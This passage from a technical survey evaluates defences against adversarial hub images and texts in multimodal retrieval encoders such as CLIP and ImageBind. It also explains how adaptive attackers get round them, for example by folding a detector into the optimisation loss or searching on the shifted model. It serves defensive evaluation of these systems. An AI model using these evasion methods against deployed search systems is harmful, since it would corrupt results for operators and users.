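An unsuitable bank can also make ordinary searches worse. In one test of video search, the right video came first for 14.9% of queries without any correction and 17.0% with a bank of 5,000 suitable queries. Plain normalisation with the formula above lowered the figure to 11.6% when the bank held film descriptions. Bogolin and colleagues therefore apply the correction only when the top result has also come first for at least one bank query. Under this rule, accuracy with the film descriptions was 14.9%, the same as without correction.

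CLIP ranked the right photograph first for 30.3% of MSCOCO captions without the correction and 34.8% with it. Defences rarely improve ordinary results, and an operator might want this one even if nobody were attacking the system.

Zhang and colleagues tested the defence against adversarial hubs, using the ImageBind model and the MSCOCO dataset. They tried universal hubs, hubs for one cluster of similar captions, and hubs for captions containing a chosen word. The figures are percentages of the captions each hub was meant to match.

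| Hub | First, no defence | First, with defence | Top ten, no defence | Top ten, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | 85.1 | 0.0 | 99.0 | 12.2 |
| One word | 28.6 | 22.9 | 61.7 | 53.6 |
| One cluster | 100.0 | 95.3 | 100.0 | 99.0 |

The defence was almost completely successful against the universal hub. The right photograph came first for 49.7% of captions, up from 10.9%, and the hub's typical rank fell from first to about 700th. But the cluster hubs still ranked first for nearly all their target captions. The defence even made them harder to notice, because it reduced how often they ranked first for other captions from 8.6% to 0.1%.

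The defence therefore makes broad attacks harder but does not prevent narrow ones. A cluster held only 25 captions on average, so an attacker would need to upload hundreds of cluster hubs to reach as many captions as a single universal hub had reached.

These results are for the most thorough version of the defence, which repeats its calculations whenever someone adds an item. Zhang and colleagues consider this too much computation for a large search engine. An operator could update the calculations periodically, but a new hub would then work until the next update. Another version compares each item only with its nearest bank queries and runs more than 100 times faster. Against this version, the universal hub came first for only 3.3% of captions but was back in the top ten for 45.2%.

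None of these hubs was designed to evade the defence. Zhang and colleagues expect an adaptive attacker to do better, but left testing this to future work.

Zhang and colleagues did run an adaptive attack on a simpler defence, which compresses, blurs, flips or otherwise alters each image before embedding it. Even without an attack, these changes meant that the right photograph came first for 14.1% fewer captions on average. When the search for a hub included the same changes, the resulting hub still came first for 24.6% of captions. That is well below 85.1%, but far more than for any natural hub.

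### Moving images and texts closer together

The shift that Freiberger and colleagues used to test the role of the modality gap is also a possible defence. If Δ is the average image embedding minus the average text embedding, they replaced each image embedding x and text embedding y with

x′ = x − λΔ and y′ = y + λΔ.

λ was set to 0.25 so that the model would keep most of its accuracy. The defence takes little compute because it only adds one fixed vector to each kind of embedding. The table gives the percentage of real images that scored lower than the master image.

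| Search method | Old image, original model | Old image, shifted model | New image, shifted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from random pixels | 99.92 | 3.2 | 63.2 |
| Projected gradient descent from a photograph | 99.76 | 1.92 | 44.64 |
| Evolutionary search | 97.92 | 1.28 | 38.64 |

Freiberger and colleagues made the new images on the shifted model, so the last column shows how well an attacker who knows about the defence can do. The defence still lowered the attacker's best result by 37 points, but testing with only the old images would have suggested a drop of 97 points.

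A simplified example with invented positions may explain the difference. Suppose that along the direction of the gap, texts are at 0, real images at 1 and an old master image at 0.2. The shift moves the texts to 0.25, the real images to 0.75 and the master image to −0.05. This brings the real images closer to the texts, from 1 away to 0.5, but moves the master image farther from them, from 0.2 away to 0.3. An attacker who knows the shift can place a new master image at 0.5, which the defence moves to 0.25, where the texts are.

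Freiberger and colleagues also retrained CLIP to recognise master images. They added a random noise image and a master image to each training batch, both labelled with a special token for inputs unlike real photographs, and kept improving the master image as the model changed. After one pass through ImageNet, the model gave low scores to noise and to the original master image. But a new search from scratch produced a master image that scored about as well on every target class as real images of that class.

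### A detector for master images

A detector tries to remove adversarial images before they reach the encoder, without changing the encoder itself. Freiberger and colleagues trained a VGG-19 classifier to spot the visible artefacts in master images. They used 80,000 images, half of them photographs and half master images made from those photographs. They kept 10,000 of the images for the final test, and the detector classified 99.01% of those correctly.

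Freiberger and colleagues tested the detector only on master images made by projected gradient descent on one small CLIP transformer, with 25 target classes and 100 steps instead of the 1,000 in the main experiments. They did not test it on images from the evolutionary search or from random pixels, on images made for other encoders, or on images designed to avoid detection. An attacker could add the detector's output to the loss and search for an image that fools both networks. VGG-19 is unlikely to be a serious obstacle, since it was one of the six networks that universal perturbations fooled in 2017.

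The accuracy also depends on half the test images being adversarial. Suppose a collection of a million images contains 100 master images, and the detector misclassifies 0.99% of each kind. It would catch 99 of the master images but also flag about 9,900 harmless ones, so only 1% of its alarms would be correct. An operator could raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but would then miss more attacks.

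### Filtering unnatural text

Hub texts for CLIP are strings of unrelated words and fragments, which suggests filtering them out with a language model. The usual measure is perplexity,

PPL = exp( −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) ),

where p is the probability that the language model gives to each of the n tokens after seeing the ones before it. If every token has a probability of 1/50, the perplexity is 50. Ordinary sentences have low values and random strings very high ones.

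Deguchi and colleagues recommend filtering texts by perplexity but did not test it. They warn that calculating perplexity for every text takes a lot of computation, and that a filter could also remove useful texts that contain many technical terms or new words. A search engine for medical images, for example, might lose some of its most precise captions.

An adaptive attacker would search only among fluent texts. Song and colleagues did this for triggers in 2020, and their more natural phrases were weaker but still effective. Requiring fluency may weaken hub texts more, since the Japanese text for COMET outscored a small translation model only after it became gibberish. But Deguchi and colleagues were not trying to keep the text fluent, and a search designed to do so might find a better one.

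Perplexity filters cannot help against fixed texts that are already fluent. For example, Zhao and colleagues fooled ten automatic judges with an English sentence that would pass any reasonable filter.

### Comparing unrelated encoders

If a hub is specific to one encoder, a second encoder should reveal it. An operator could embed every item with both encoders and reject those that rank highly for many queries in only one. Deguchi and colleagues mention that other encoders might detect hub texts, but neither they nor Zhang and colleagues tested such a defence.

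The best evidence for checking with a second encoder is indirect and comes from the transfer experiments by Zhang and colleagues. Hubs made on three encoders reached the top ten for only 0.7% of captions on an unrelated ResNet-50 encoder and 1.1% on AudioCLIP. They typically ranked about 760th and 600th out of 5,000, respectively. A check with either encoder would have exposed these hubs.

The second encoder must differ substantially from the first. Cluster hubs made on ImageBind also ranked first for all their target captions on its close relative, OpenCLIP, so comparing these two encoders would have exposed none of the hubs.

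A second encoder also makes ordinary mistakes. Suppose the operator shows only images that both encoders rank in the top ten. The ResNet-50 encoder ranks the right photograph that high for 64.1% of captions, so the rule would hide it for more than a third. A looser rule would hide fewer of the right photographs but make it easier for hubs to get through. Running two encoders also roughly doubles the computation and storage the collection needs.

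The main unknown is whether an attacker who knows both encoders can make one input that is a hub for both. Huang et al. and Schaeffer et al. optimised attacks on several models at once, which suggests that this is possible, but their attacks did not have to rank first in search results. Cross-encoder comparison is promising, but it will have no direct evidence until someone tries to optimise hubs on two unrelated encoders together.

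### What a fair test must include

A fair test has to let the attacker run a new search against the complete defended system. If D is the defence and f the encoder, the attacker should optimise f(D(x + v)) rather than f(x + v), and should know the threshold of any detector and the contents of any query bank. Some defences merely make gradients uninformative, so the test should also include inputs transferred from similar models and attacks that don't need gradients, such as evolutionary search.

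The attacks used to test a defence should differ in form and aim. An image encoder should be tested against faint perturbations, patches and unrestricted images, and a search engine against both universal and concept-specific hubs. The worst result matters more than the average, because an attacker can choose the method. If a defence blocks three kinds of attack completely and a fourth succeeds 96% of the time, the average success rate is only 24%, but an informed attacker will use the fourth.

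Each attack should first succeed without the defence, since blocking an attack that never worked is not evidence that the defence works. The queries or images used to make the attack must be separate from those used to test it. If a defence compares encoders, the attacker should be allowed to optimise against all of them together, and testers should report which encoders share weights or training data.

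The test should use the version of the defence that an operator could run in practice, including any delay between updates. It should measure accuracy on ordinary inputs and the number of false alarms at a realistic rate of attack. It should also give the attacker a realistic amount of time and computing power. The search for a CLIP hub text took only a few hours, so an attacker could repeat it many times.
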